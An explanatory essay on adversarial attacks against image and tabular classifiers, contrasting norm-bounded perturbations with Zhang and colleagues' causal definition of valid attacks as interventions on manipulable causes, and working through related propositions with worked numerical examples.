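# Adversarial attacks as interventions on manipulable causes: what makes an attack on a classifier valid

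## Background: adversarial examples and causal graphs

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers need a rule for which changes count. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a panda with one of a dog, the answer "dog" is correct, so the swap is not an attack. The usual rule is that the change must be small under some norm, a mathematical measure of length. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed judging the change by which causes of the input the adversary had to set to produce it. Their proposal draws on two fields that developed mostly separately, the study of adversarial examples in deep learning and the theory of causal graphs.

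### Adversarial examples and the norm bound

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a search for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error. A hardly perceptible change could make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also cause an error in a second network trained on a different part of the data. A common example, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly, while it gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to a human.

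*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixel values. If an attacker moves every value by ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with n, but no single value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, so moving each by 8/255 shifts the sum by about 96 average weights. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them. In their test on a linear model, a logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error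 rate from 1.6% to 99%, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves an input x one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss L, the number that training is meant to reduce, giving x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, moves the result back within the permitted distance of x if it has gone outside.

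Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For an image x with label y, the attacker looks for the change δ, within a set S of allowed changes, that maximizes the loss. The trainer then picks the network's parameters θ to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data distribution D. In practice, the trainer attacks each training image, usually with PGD, and trains the network on the altered images. This is called adversarial training.

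All the assumptions about the attacker sit in S. A common choice, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also use, is

S = {δ : ||δ||∞ ≤ 8/255}

The symbol ||δ||∞ (the "max norm") is the largest change to any one value. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this S lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to eight levels. An attack under such a limit is called a norm-bounded attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed papers on defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and found more than fifty that followed what they called the standard rules, under which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε under some norm.

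The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change in S. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so researchers attack the classifier and count the images it still gets right. That gives only an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. Gilmer and his co-authors count 18 published defences that turned out weaker than first reported once other researchers attacked them properly. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) standardised the procedure with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and they also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

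Progress under these rules has been slow. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry's group reached 46% accuracy in 2017 against the strongest attacks they tried. The top model on an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard reached 66.6%, and Bartoldson's group reached 74% in 2024. By then, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was close to 100%.

The norm bound stands in for a claim about meaning, that the change to an image is too small to alter its class. In the min-max formula, the loss compares the network's answer for x + δ with y, the label of the *unchanged* image. This makes sense only if y is still the right answer after every change in S. Croce and colleagues say explicitly that researchers choose the limit so that the true label should stay the same. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture perceptual similarity between images, and they named better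 measures of it as a direction for future work.

The earliest argument for a small limit on pixel changes was narrow and hard to dispute. An 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of the range, and Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not react to a difference that the camera or file format would discard. This argument does not justify a limit of 8/255, which is eight times that threshold, or their own limit of 0.25 for handwritten digits, which is larger still. They defended 0.25 on the grounds that each pixel of a digit means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without trouble. That defense is specific to one dataset, so a limit for any other dataset needs its own justification.

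The norm limit can fail as a stand-in in both directions. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some changes inside the 8/255 limit alter the class that human viewers see.

### Structural causal models

A norm compares two images and takes no account of how either came about. Causal models describe exactly that. In the standard form, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out, a structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable:

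Vᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

The parents of a variable are its direct causes. The term Uᵢ is exogenous noise, the part of the variable that its causes in the model do not determine. The sign ":=" marks a one-way assignment in which the right side produces the left, so rearranging the equation would misdescribe the mechanism. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect turns the list of assignments into a graph. Researchers usually also assume that the arrows form no loops and that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes.

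The graph below adapts an example from *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) and adds stained fingers. The target, the variable a classifier must predict, is lung cancer.

```
smoking      →  lung cancer  ←  genetics
lung cancer  →  coughing     ←  allergy
lung cancer  →  fatigue
smoking      →  stained fingers
```

Smoking and genetics are parents of the target, lung cancer. Coughing and fatigue are its children, meaning its direct effects. Allergy is a co-parent because it shares a child with lung cancer, although no arrow joins the two. Parents, children and co-parents make up the target's Markov blanket. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (2025) gives the equation P(Y|X) = P(Y|X_MB), where X holds all the observed features and X_MB those in the blanket. This means that a predictor that has the whole blanket gains nothing from any other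 feature. Stained fingers are outside the blanket because they are related to lung cancer only through smoking.

Allergy is a member of the set even though, on its own, it carries no information about cancer. A doctor who hears a cough will want to know about allergies, because an allergy could account for the cough.

Much of causal theory is about the difference between observing that a variable has a value and setting it to that value. In an invented example, 20% of people smoke, 80% of people with stained fingers smoke, and 10% of smokers and 1% of everyone else get lung cancer. Among people with stained fingers, the cancer rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. If we instead dye the fingers of people picked at random, their cancer rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, the same as in the whole population. Dyeing cuts the causal link from smoking to stained fingers, so a stain is no longer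 evidence of smoking.

The notation for the second case is do(fingers = stained). To compute the effects of such a *hard intervention*, one replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes the arrows into that variable from the graph. Giving a patient a cough suppressant is roughly do(coughing = none). It doesn't remove the cancer, and the absence of coughing is no longer evidence against cancer.

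Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2024), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, contrast this with soft interventions, which change a variable's equation without cutting the variable off from its causes. The simplest is the *additive intervention*, Vᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ) + δᵢ. For example, a drug that lowers everyone's blood pressure by ten points shifts the result, but the usual causes still affect it. The x + δ in the min-max formula has the same form, with the image as the shifted variable.

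Both operations rest on modularity, the assumption that intervening on one variable leaves the mechanisms of the others unchanged. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate it with weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different spreads of altitude, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature will probably differ between them. The physical process by which altitude affects temperature should be much the same in both. A model of temperature given altitude that was fitted in one country can therefore be used in the other, while a model of altitude given temperature will need refitting. Modularity can fail when the variables are badly chosen. For example, if the cough suppressant also made people tired, using it to set the cough would change the equation for fatigue.

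### Counterfactuals

We use interventions to predict what would happen in a new case, and counterfactuals to describe what would have happened in a particular case if one variable had been different. The causal definition of a valid attack involves a counterfactual, since it starts from a particular input and keeps that input's class and fixed causes at their original values.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen work through an example with two variables, here renamed A and B:

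A := U_A
B := 3A + U_B

Both noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone observes A = 2 and B = 6.5 and asks what B would have been if A had been 1.

1. Recover the noise. From the first equation, U_A = 2. From the second, U_B = 6.5 − 3 × 2 = 0.5.
2. Set the variable. Replace the first equation with A := 1.
3. Recompute its effects, keeping the recovered noise. B = 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

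Textbooks call these steps abduction, action and prediction. For a fresh case under do(A = 1), U_B is unknown, so B is normally distributed around 3. For the observed case, abduction gives U_B = 0.5, so B has a single value. An additive intervention follows the same steps. Raising A by 1 in this case gives A = 3 and B = 9.5.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, stresses that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the model, including how the noise enters. In the example, if the second equation were B := A × (3 + U_B), the same observation would give U_B = 0.25, and the answer would be 3.25 instead of 3.5. The single observed pair fits both equations, so it can't show which is right. The difficulty is much worse with photographs, because nobody can write down the equation that turns an object, a camera and the light into pixels.

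### Discriminative and generative classifiers

There are two broad ways to build a classifier. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, directly. Most neural networks for image recognition are of this kind. A generative classifier learns how likely each class is to produce the input, p(x|y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x)

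To classify a handwritten digit, a classifier that uses Bayes' rule computes ten likelihoods, one for each digit, multiplies each by how common that digit is, and picks the digit with the largest product. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for all ten digits, so it does not affect the choice.

In most image tasks the class is a cause of the image: a person means to write a 7, and the strokes follow. There the generative route runs along the causal arrow. With the fuller graph of a medical problem, Zhang and colleagues write the rule as

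p(y|a,x,c) = p(y|a) p(x|y,c) / Σ_y′ p(y′|a) p(x|y′,c)

where a stands for the parents of the target, x for its children and c for the co-parents. Take a smoker with a cough, and ignore genetics and fatigue. As before, p(y|a) puts the chance of cancer at 10%. Suppose that, without an allergy, 80% of people with cancer cough and 10% of people without it do; with an allergy, the figures are 90% and 60%. For a smoker who has no allergy, the cough raises the chance of cancer to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. For one who has an allergy, it comes to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or 14%. How common allergies are appears nowhere in the formula. If they became twice as frequent, both answers would stand.

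By Bayes' rule, a discriminative and a generative classifier that had each learned their probabilities perfectly would return the same answers. In practice, they differ in what they learn from limited data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) attributes this difference to the training objective. A discriminative network can reduce its loss using a few features that happen to correlate with the label in the training set, and learning more features then reduces the loss only slightly. A generative model has to model the whole input, including the features that really define the class. This is a harder problem, and according to *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), deep generative classifiers have had limited accuracy on images even where they resisted adversarial examples better.

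## The definition: a valid attack sets only manipulable causes

Zhang and colleagues begin with the causes of the input X and sort them into three groups. Y is the target. M holds the manipulable causes, those that someone can set artificially. Z holds the fixed causes, which nobody can set in the application at hand. Their running example is a handwritten digit. X is the image and Y is the digit, which here means the digit the writer intended. Z includes the writing style, and M includes rotation and shifts within the frame. As a structural equation:

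X := f(Y, Z, M, U)

U is exogenous noise, such as a tremor in the hand.

Every dataset, they argue, comes about through interventions of some kind, so defining a valid attack amounts to saying which variables the adversary may set. Their answer is M alone. An attack is valid if some intervention on M, with Y and Z left at their original values, produces the changed input. To check a proposed attack, one holds the digit, the style and the noise as they were, sets M to a new value m, and recomputes the image. For an image x with original values y, z and u, the adversary can reach the set

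R(x) = { f(y, z, m, u) : m is a value the adversary can set }

R(x) replaces the norm ball, the set of all images within distance ε of x. Suppose M is just the angle of the digit and images have 28 by 28 pixels. Then R(x) is a single loop through a space of 784 dimensions, while the norm ball extends a short way in all 784 directions. Most rotations of the digit lie far outside the ball, which consists almost entirely of images that no rotation can produce.

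### Three graphs before the attack, one after it

In all three of Zhang and colleagues' example graphs, Y, Z and M cause X. The graphs differ in how M relates to Y in ordinary data, before any attack.

```
(a)  Y → X,  Z → X,  M → X
(b)  the arrows of (a), plus Y → M
(c)  the arrows of (a), plus a common cause of Y and M
```

In graph (a), a digit's tilt is unrelated to which digit it is. Graph (b) would fit writers who tilt their 1s more than their 0s. Graph (c) would fit a sorting office that serves a district whose postcodes begin with 9 and has a scanner that feeds paper crookedly. The office affects both which digits appear and how they tilt, but digit and tilt don't affect each other.

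Under (b) and (c), tilt is evidence about the digit until an adversary sets it, just as stained fingers are evidence of smoking until someone dyes them. The intervention do(M = 30°) reduces both graphs to (a). Zhang and colleagues therefore build their classifier on graph (a) alone, whatever the training data looked like:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) p(z) p(y) p(x|y, z, m)

The attack doesn't change the last factor because of modularity. A 7 looks the same whether its writer or an adversary tilted it, so a classifier can learn from clean images how tilt changes a digit and use that knowledge on attacked ones.

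One NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper thought the do-notation was unnecessary because ordinary conditioning would suffice. The reviewer is right about graph (a), and the paper uses the equality p(x, y|do(m = 0)) = p(x, y|m = 0) in training. In graphs (b) and (c), however, p(y|do(m)) equals p(y), while p(y|m) does not. For example, someone who has learned that 1s tend to lean confuses p(y|m) with p(y|do(m)) if they treat an adversary's tilt as evidence of a 1.

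### Why Y and Z are off limits

Zhang and colleagues exclude Y because setting it changes the right answer, as swapping the panda for a dog does. They exclude the ancestors of Y for the same reason. For example, the postcode in the writer's mind is a cause of the digit, and a different postcode usually means a different digit. Two postcodes can share a digit, so swapping them doesn't always change Y, but Zhang and colleagues still exclude all causes of Y. This exclusion has more serious consequences for people such as loan applicants, who can act on the real causes of the outcome.

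Z is excluded because the adversary cannot manipulate it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a genetic cause, which is often difficult to intervene on. Which causes belong in Z therefore depends on the adversary's tools. Writing style is fixed for someone who can only turn the paper, but not for someone with software that imitates handwriting. In their closing summary, Zhang and colleagues drop the condition on Z and exclude only the target and its ancestors. Under that looser wording, a 7 redrawn in another person's hand would be a valid attack even for an adversary who could not produce it. But they argue for the stricter wording, which the definition needs if it is to describe real adversaries.

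For tabular data, where the classifier sees many separate variables, the rule is defined on the Markov blanket of the target Y. The adversary may act on Y's children and on the other parents of those children, but not on Y's own parents. In the lung cancer graph, suppressing a cough or provoking an allergy would be a valid attack, but making someone smoke would not, because smoking causes the cancer that the classifier is supposed to detect.

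*Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the exclusion of Y and its parents and also requires that the effects of an intervention carry through to every variable downstream. Its example is a credit-scoring model that takes both income and the debt-to-income ratio as inputs. An adversary who changes the income but not the ratio describes an applicant who cannot exist.

The same problem can arise with digits. Suppose a writer given a thick marker by the adversary writes larger, rounder digits. The pen (M) is manipulable and partly determines the style (Z), so holding Z at its original value would give an image that nobody would have written. The three graphs above avoid this problem only because none of them has an arrow from M to Z. Cai and colleagues allow the hidden causes of an image to affect one another, and they recompute each effect by abduction, action and prediction.

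They also complain that earlier causal work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, offers no proper way to generate adversarial examples. This is fair, because the definition tests an attack that someone has already proposed, and even the test requires f. Their own method also needs the causal process, and they call obtaining it an open challenge.

### A digit in four cases

To compare the causal definition with a norm limit, the table applies both to four invented changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the limit is 0.25, which Goodfellow and colleagues used for digits.

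| Change | Cause that differs | Largest pixel change | Norm limit of 0.25 | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scanner setting dims the whole image by 10% | Brightness (M) | 0.1 | Within | Valid |
| The adversary tilts a 7 by 30° | Rotation (M) | About 1 | Outside | Valid |
| The writer means 9 instead of 4, and closes the top with a very faint stroke | Digit (Y) | 0.2 | Within | Not valid |
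| The writer means 2 instead of 7 | Digit (Y) | About 1 | Outside | Not valid |

The two rules give the same result for the dimmed image and the swapped digit. They give different results for the tilted 7, which anyone can still read, and for the faint stroke, which turns a 4 into a 9 while staying within the norm limit.

A smudge on the scanner glass could leave the same grey mark across the top of a real 4 as the faint stroke in the carelessly written 9. The two images would match in every pixel, but the mark on the 4 would come from dirt, which belongs to M, and Y would still be 4. Under the causal definition, two identical images can therefore get different verdicts, because validity depends on how an image was produced as well as on its pixels.

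Under the causal definition, the size of a change does not affect whether an attack is valid. If the adversary can turn the paper, tilts of 5° and 180° are equally valid.

### Earlier proposals to drop the norm ball

Zhang and colleagues were not the first to want a different rule. Two years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had adopted a definition with no distance in it: an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. They then sorted attackers by the inputs they can supply:

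- a change to a given input that no human could detect
- any change to a given input that preserves its content
- any input that would not look suspicious
- any input that carries a required payload, such as an advertisement in spam or working code in malware
- any input at all

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for instance, has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The match must stay watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a large border. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers needed to make an undetectable change, but found no compelling example.

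A few months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers would see all of its code, and would win if every human judge saw an unambiguous bird in their image and the classifier confidently answered "bicycle", or the reverse. The classifier had to label 80% of a private set of clean images correctly, so it could not abstain on everything. The first defence to last 90 days unbroken would take half the prize money.

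Like the causal definition, both proposals consider what an attacker can do, but they differ from it in how they determine the true class. Brown and colleagues have judges decide it by looking at the finished picture. Zhang and colleagues take it from the cause of the picture, so their rule needs a causal graph instead of a judge. The difference matters for pictures that no longer show what caused them.

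### Everything depends on what counts as M

Suppose M contains both a rotation r and arbitrary pixel noise n, so that

X := g(Y, Z, r) + n

The adversary can produce any image x′ by setting n = x′ − g(y, z, r). Every image is then reachable from every other, and the definition excludes nothing. For example, the adversary can add noise that turns a 7 into a flawless 2 and claim that Y is still 7.

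This is not a far-fetched reading. Zhang and colleagues list noise beside shift and rotation among the manipulations that M should represent, and they describe existing adversarial attacks as interventions on M. One could respond by limiting the noise. But with the rotation held fixed and n restricted to ||n||∞ ≤ ε, the reachable set becomes

R(x) = { x + n : ||n||∞ ≤ ε }

which is the ordinary norm ball. A norm-bounded attack is thus a special case of the causal definition, the case in which M is pixel noise with a limited range.

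Later work can introduce a new causal graph and still permit the usual set of changes, a norm ball around the image. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) also hold that defining valid interventions means deciding which variables or mechanisms in the graph someone can intervene on. They choose a perturbation that the attacker adds to the finished image, and in the experiments they cap it at 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

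Which attacks count as valid depends on M, which has to be chosen from facts about the adversary. A person who forges a cheque controls the ink, the paper and where the writing sits, but usually not the array of pixels inside the bank's scanner. Cai and colleagues likewise point out that attacks on raw pixels fail when the attacker has no access to the digital input. A person who uploads an image file to a website can set every pixel, so the definition rules out no change to the image, and researchers have to fall back on a norm or on human judges.

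Data cannot settle the choice either. A set of clean digits doesn't show whether slant comes from a fixed habit of the writer or from the angle of the page. The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted the do-notation also pointed out that the part of the classifier reserved for Z might still pick up factors that an adversary can manipulate.

I think someone has to specify the manipulable causes for each application before the definition can be used. The min-max formula also leaves the set of allowed changes open, but the causal version is better because an engineer can check what has been specified. An engineer can inspect a bank's scanner to find out whether a forger can write to its memory, but no comparable inspection would show that 0.25 is the right limit for a digit.

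### A valid attack can hide the class

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The adversary has set only the rotation, and the writer still meant 6, so the attack is valid. A classifier that answers "9" is wrong by the definition, although anyone shown the picture would also say 9. Shifts can make the digit impossible to identify. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, each digit fits a box of 20 by 20 pixels in the middle of a 28 by 28 frame, so a shift of 24 pixels pushes it out of the frame. Y is unchanged, but the frame is blank, so no classifier can do better than guess the most common digit, which is right about one time in ten.

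"Label-preserving" can therefore mean that the cause Y is unchanged, or that the picture still supports the original answer. The causal definition guarantees only that Y is unchanged. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper remarked that manipulations will not affect the label "by definition". This is true if the label is the digit the writer meant, but a manipulation can still affect which digit a reader can make out.

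Whether the input X causes the label Y or Y causes X in a dataset depends on how people collected it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) separates two cases. If the label exists first and the input follows from it, Y causes X, as when a reviewer forms an opinion of a film and then writes about it. If the input exists first and annotators label it, X causes Y.

If the image caused the label (M → X → Y), every manipulable cause of the image would be an ancestor of the label, and the rule against setting ancestors of Y would forbid every attack. The definition therefore makes sense only where Y is a fact settled before the image existed, such as the writer's intention or the animal in front of a camera. For a label like "attractive face", there may be no fact beyond the annotators' opinion.

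Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, work with the arrow from image to label and arrive at a rival test. A change δ is valid if it leaves the causal effect of the image on the label as it was:

P(Y | do(X = x + δ)) = P(Y | do(X = x))

The upside-down 6 and the blank frame both fail this test. A valid attack exploits a correlation that the network has learned to rely on. For example, vertical edges often occur together with the digit 1, so a network may learn to count edges instead of recognising the shape. An attacker can then add a few stray edges to another digit, which changes the count but not the shape or the right answer.

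This test requires someone to know how the image determines the label. Tang and colleagues equate this with the picture's "semantic structures", so in practice the test again relies on a human judge or a small norm. It fills the gap in the definition of Zhang and colleagues, but unlike that definition, it does not address whether an adversary could produce the change.

Requiring both conditions would exclude too much for security purposes. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack on self-driving cars that works by knocking over a stop sign and requires no knowledge of machine learning. No camera can read a sign that is lying face down, but the junction still has a stop sign and the car should still stop. A rule that excluded every unreadable input would therefore exclude this attack. Still, it would be odd to count this as a failure of the image classifier. Another part of the car has to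 handle the problem, since the car must cope with missing signs anyway.

Whether a classifier can recover the class can also depend on the other images it receives. It can't tell a single upside-down 6 from a 9, but it could if the 6 were on a page of upside-down digits, because the 2s, 4s and 7s would show that the page was rotated. Zhang and colleagues designed their classifier to adjust to batches of unlabelled test images, so it could in principle use such clues, though no batch would help it classify a blank frame.

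### Attacks that look at the label

Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about gradient attacks. They describe recent adversarial attacks as a particular type of intervention on M when they introduce the definition. But when they test their classifier against FGSM and PGD, they warn that these attacks are "not guaranteed to be valid", because the manipulation depends on Y and so risks changing the true class.

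Both attacks do use the label, since they raise a loss that compares the network's answer with y. But the warning conflates two defects. The adversary may consult Y when choosing M, or the changed image may no longer belong to its original class, and either can occur without the other.

Whether an attack depends on the label Y does not determine whether the digits stay legible. An adversary could rotate every 7 clockwise by 5° and every other digit anticlockwise by 5°. This choice depends only on Y, and every digit remains legible. Another adversary could ignore Y and add so much random noise to each image that nobody can read the digits. Using Y to choose the attack adds an arrow from Y to M but none from M to Y, so it doesn't change which digit the writer meant.

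The warning can be read more charitably. FGSM changes an image in the direction that lowers the probability the network assigns to y. If the network has learned the features that make an image a 7, a change in that direction may well remove some of them. The danger is therefore real, but it comes from the direction and size of the change, and only studies with human viewers can show how often it occurs.

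Consulting Y does, however, break the independence of M and Y. The intervention do(M = 30°) sets the same angle for every digit, so the angle carries no information about the digit. If an adversary chooses the angle based on the digit, the angle does carry such information, which a classifier built on graph (a) will handle incorrectly. The attack is valid in the sense that it sets only M, but it falls outside the model that Zhang and colleagues derive from their definition.

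*CausalAdv*, which shares an author with the 2020 paper, handles this by changing the type of intervention. In its graph, the original image X, the label Y and the network's parameters θ cause the perturbation E.

E := 𝓜(X, Y, θ, U_E)

Here 𝓜 is the attacker's procedure and U_E is any randomness in it, such as the random starting point that PGD often uses. The hard intervention do(E = 0) restores the clean images. An attack is a soft intervention that keeps the arrows into E but replaces 𝓜 with a procedure that searches for the network's errors. Other familiar attacks also remove an arrow, either the one from θ, so that the attacker doesn't know the network's parameters, or the one from X, so that the same perturbation is used on every image.

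An appendix contrasts this soft intervention with the hard intervention on a hidden variable that Zhang and colleagues assumed in the earlier paper. A soft intervention allows for an adversary who looks at the label. It does not address images that change class, and for those *CausalAdv* assumes that the perturbations are too small to notice.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their closing discussion. They designed their method for manipulations that do not depend on the class, and they leave the case where M is an effect of Y or shares a cause with it to later work. They say the design excludes gradient-based attacks, which depend on both the target and the network under attack, but that they would like to cover these attacks because they are so common. They also concede that treating all manipulations as a single variable is a simplification, and that some applications may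 need a finer graph that represents each kind of manipulation separately.

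## Theory: which variables mislead a classifier when an attacker sets them

An attack is valid if the adversary can carry it out without changing the true class, but a valid attack may still fail to fool the classifier. If an adversary can suppress a patient's cough or give the patient an allergy, both attacks are valid, but one may mislead the classifier far more than the other. Cai and colleagues worked out which variables mislead a classifier when an attacker sets them, first in a linear model small enough to solve by hand and then in three general propositions.

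### One parent, one child, one co-parent

The model has a target y and three observed variables:

```
x₁ := u₁
y  := a·x₁ + u_y
x₃ := u₃
x₂ := b·x₃ + c·y + u₂
```

Here x₁ is the parent of y, x₂ its child and x₃ its co-parent. Take a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, and let every noise term have mean 0 and variance 1. Least squares, the standard method of choosing the weights with the smallest average squared error, then gives

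ŷ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − x₃

These weights follow from the equations. The child and the co-parent together give a noisy measurement of y, since x₂ − 2x₃ = y + u₂. The parent gives a second one, since y = x₁ + u_y. Both have a noise variance of 1, so the best prediction is their average. On its own, x₃ carries no information about y and gets a weight only because the predictor has to subtract its contribution from x₂.

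If an adversary raises the child x₂ by 1, the prediction rises by 0.5 but y doesn't change. Raising the co-parent x₃ by 1 also raises x₂ by 2, so the prediction changes by 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. The predictor corrects for x₃, and the correction works no matter who set x₃.

The more informative the child is, the more an attacker can shift the prediction by changing it. If u₂ had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the weight on x₂ would be 0.91, and the average squared error would fall from 0.5 to 0.09. Raising the child by the same amount would then move the prediction nearly twice as far.

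### Changing an input without its effects

Many attacks change some inputs and hold the others fixed. Cai and colleagues call this a perturbation, as opposed to an intervention, after which they recompute everything downstream. In the linear model, adding 1 to x₃ while holding its child x₂ fixed moves the prediction by −1, twice as far as adding 1 to x₂. An adversary who controls only x₃ cannot produce this input, because x₂ would rise by 2 and the adversary could not push it back down. A test that perturbs x₃ therefore overstates the danger from this adversary.

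A perturbation can also understate the danger. If a child has effects of its own that the classifier sees, perturbing the child leaves those effects at their old values, which are partly inconsistent with the change. Cai and colleagues found in a simulation that intervening on such a child did more damage than perturbing it.

In the credit-scoring example, suppose an applicant earns 4,000 a month and pays 1,600 towards debts, a ratio of 0.40. If the income rises to 5,000, the ratio falls to 0.32. Perturbing only the income input gives the model an income of 5,000 and a ratio of 0.40, which fits only someone who pays 2,000 towards debts. Such an input might fool the model, but this applicant could not produce it by earning more.

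The example matches x₃ and x₂ only in that one variable causes the other. Income probably also helps people repay their loans, which would make it a parent of the target, and under the definition, the adversary could not change it. If an applicant lies on the form instead, they can enter any two numbers, so the graph has to include the reported figures as variables separate from the real income and debts.

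### From weights to probabilities

The three propositions concern p(y|x), the distribution that a discriminative classifier would learn from unlimited data. Proposition 1 is the Markov blanket result from the background section. It means that an attacker can affect a classifier that has learned p(y|x) perfectly only by changing the parents, children or co-parents of y.

Intervening on a child of y changes p(y|x), but intervening on a co-parent that is not also a child does not (Proposition 2). The proof uses the fact that p(y|x) is proportional to p(y | parents of y) multiplied by one factor, p(child | its parents), for each child. A hard intervention on a child deletes that child's factor, because the child no longer depends on y. The trained classifier still applies the factor, so it treats the adversary's setting as evidence about y. An intervention on a co-parent replaces only the co-parent's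 own distribution, which doesn't involve y and cancels out.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) reports a matching pattern in trained networks, which lost more accuracy under interventions when their internal representation of the label depended more on their representation of the label's children.

Both halves of Proposition 2 have conditions that matter in practice. The proof of the first half covers only hard interventions, but the statement allows any new mechanism for the child. For example, if cancer makes dry and wet coughs more likely by the same factor, a syrup that turns every dry cough into a wet one changes the mechanism of the cough, but a wet cough is exactly as good a sign of cancer as before. So p(y|x) doesn't change for any patient the doctor will meet.

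Proposition 1 requires that the classifier observe the relevant variables. In the lung cancer example, stained fingers are outside the blanket because smoking is in it. If the clinic doesn't record smoking, stains become useful evidence, and dyeing someone's fingers misleads the classifier even though the stain is neither a child nor a co-parent of cancer.

The second half of Proposition 2 is also weaker than it sounds, because an adversary can defeat a classifier without changing p(y|x). Using the figures from the background section, a smoker who coughs has a 47% chance of cancer without an allergy and a 14% chance with one. Suppose a clinic scans everyone whose chance exceeds 30%. Among smokers without allergies, it scans all those who cough and so finds 80% of the cancers. If an adversary gives every smoker an allergy, no smoker reaches 30% and the clinic finds none of their cancers. The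 probabilities the clinic computes are still correct, but the adversary has destroyed evidence, as someone does by shifting a digit out of the frame. This does not happen in the linear model, because x₃ adds a known amount to x₂ and doesn't change the noise.

Zhang and colleagues argue for generative classifiers because p(x|y,c) is stable when the co-parents c change. They claim that a generative classifier that has learned this distribution perfectly is safe from such changes, whereas a discriminative network takes in all the variables together and fails to exploit the stable mechanism. But by Proposition 2, a discriminative network that has learned its own distribution perfectly is equally safe.

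### Images, where the co-parents are hidden

Proposition 3 covers images, which a fixed process renders from latent variables, one of which is y. An intervention on the latent variables can change p(y|x) only if it changes their joint distribution. This is close to a truism, since the same distribution of latent variables, rendered the same way, gives the same images with the same labels. Cai and colleagues also argue that a change in the joint distribution nearly always changes p(y|x), and that exceptions would require its effects to cancel exactly.

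Every other cause of an image is a co-parent of y, so Proposition 2 might seem to make all of them harmless. The difference is that an image classifier doesn't observe them and has to average over their possible values. Leaving out the fixed causes,

p(y|x) ∝ p(y) Σ_m p(m) p(x|y, m)

The frequency of allergies cancelled out of the medical formula, but p(m) remains in this one. Suppose half of all digits are 6s and half are 9s, and one page in a hundred is upside down. A picture that looks like a 9 is then a real 9 with probability 99%. If an adversary inverts every page, the same picture is always a 6. The classifier could allow for the inversion if it also received the angle of the page as an input.

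However, the claim that exceptions are rare does not hold for legible images. A 7 tilted by 30° resembles no other digit, so p(7|x) is about 1 whether such tilts are common or rare. An adversary who tilts every page changes the joint distribution of the causes but not p(y|x). A network that misreads the tilted 7 does so because it saw few tilted digits in training and never learned the right value of p(y|x) for them. The same applies to the altered panda, which people still recognise. The propositions explain how an adversary can mislead a classifier that has learned its training distribution perfectly, but most known adversarial examples exploit the fact that actual networks have learned it imperfectly.

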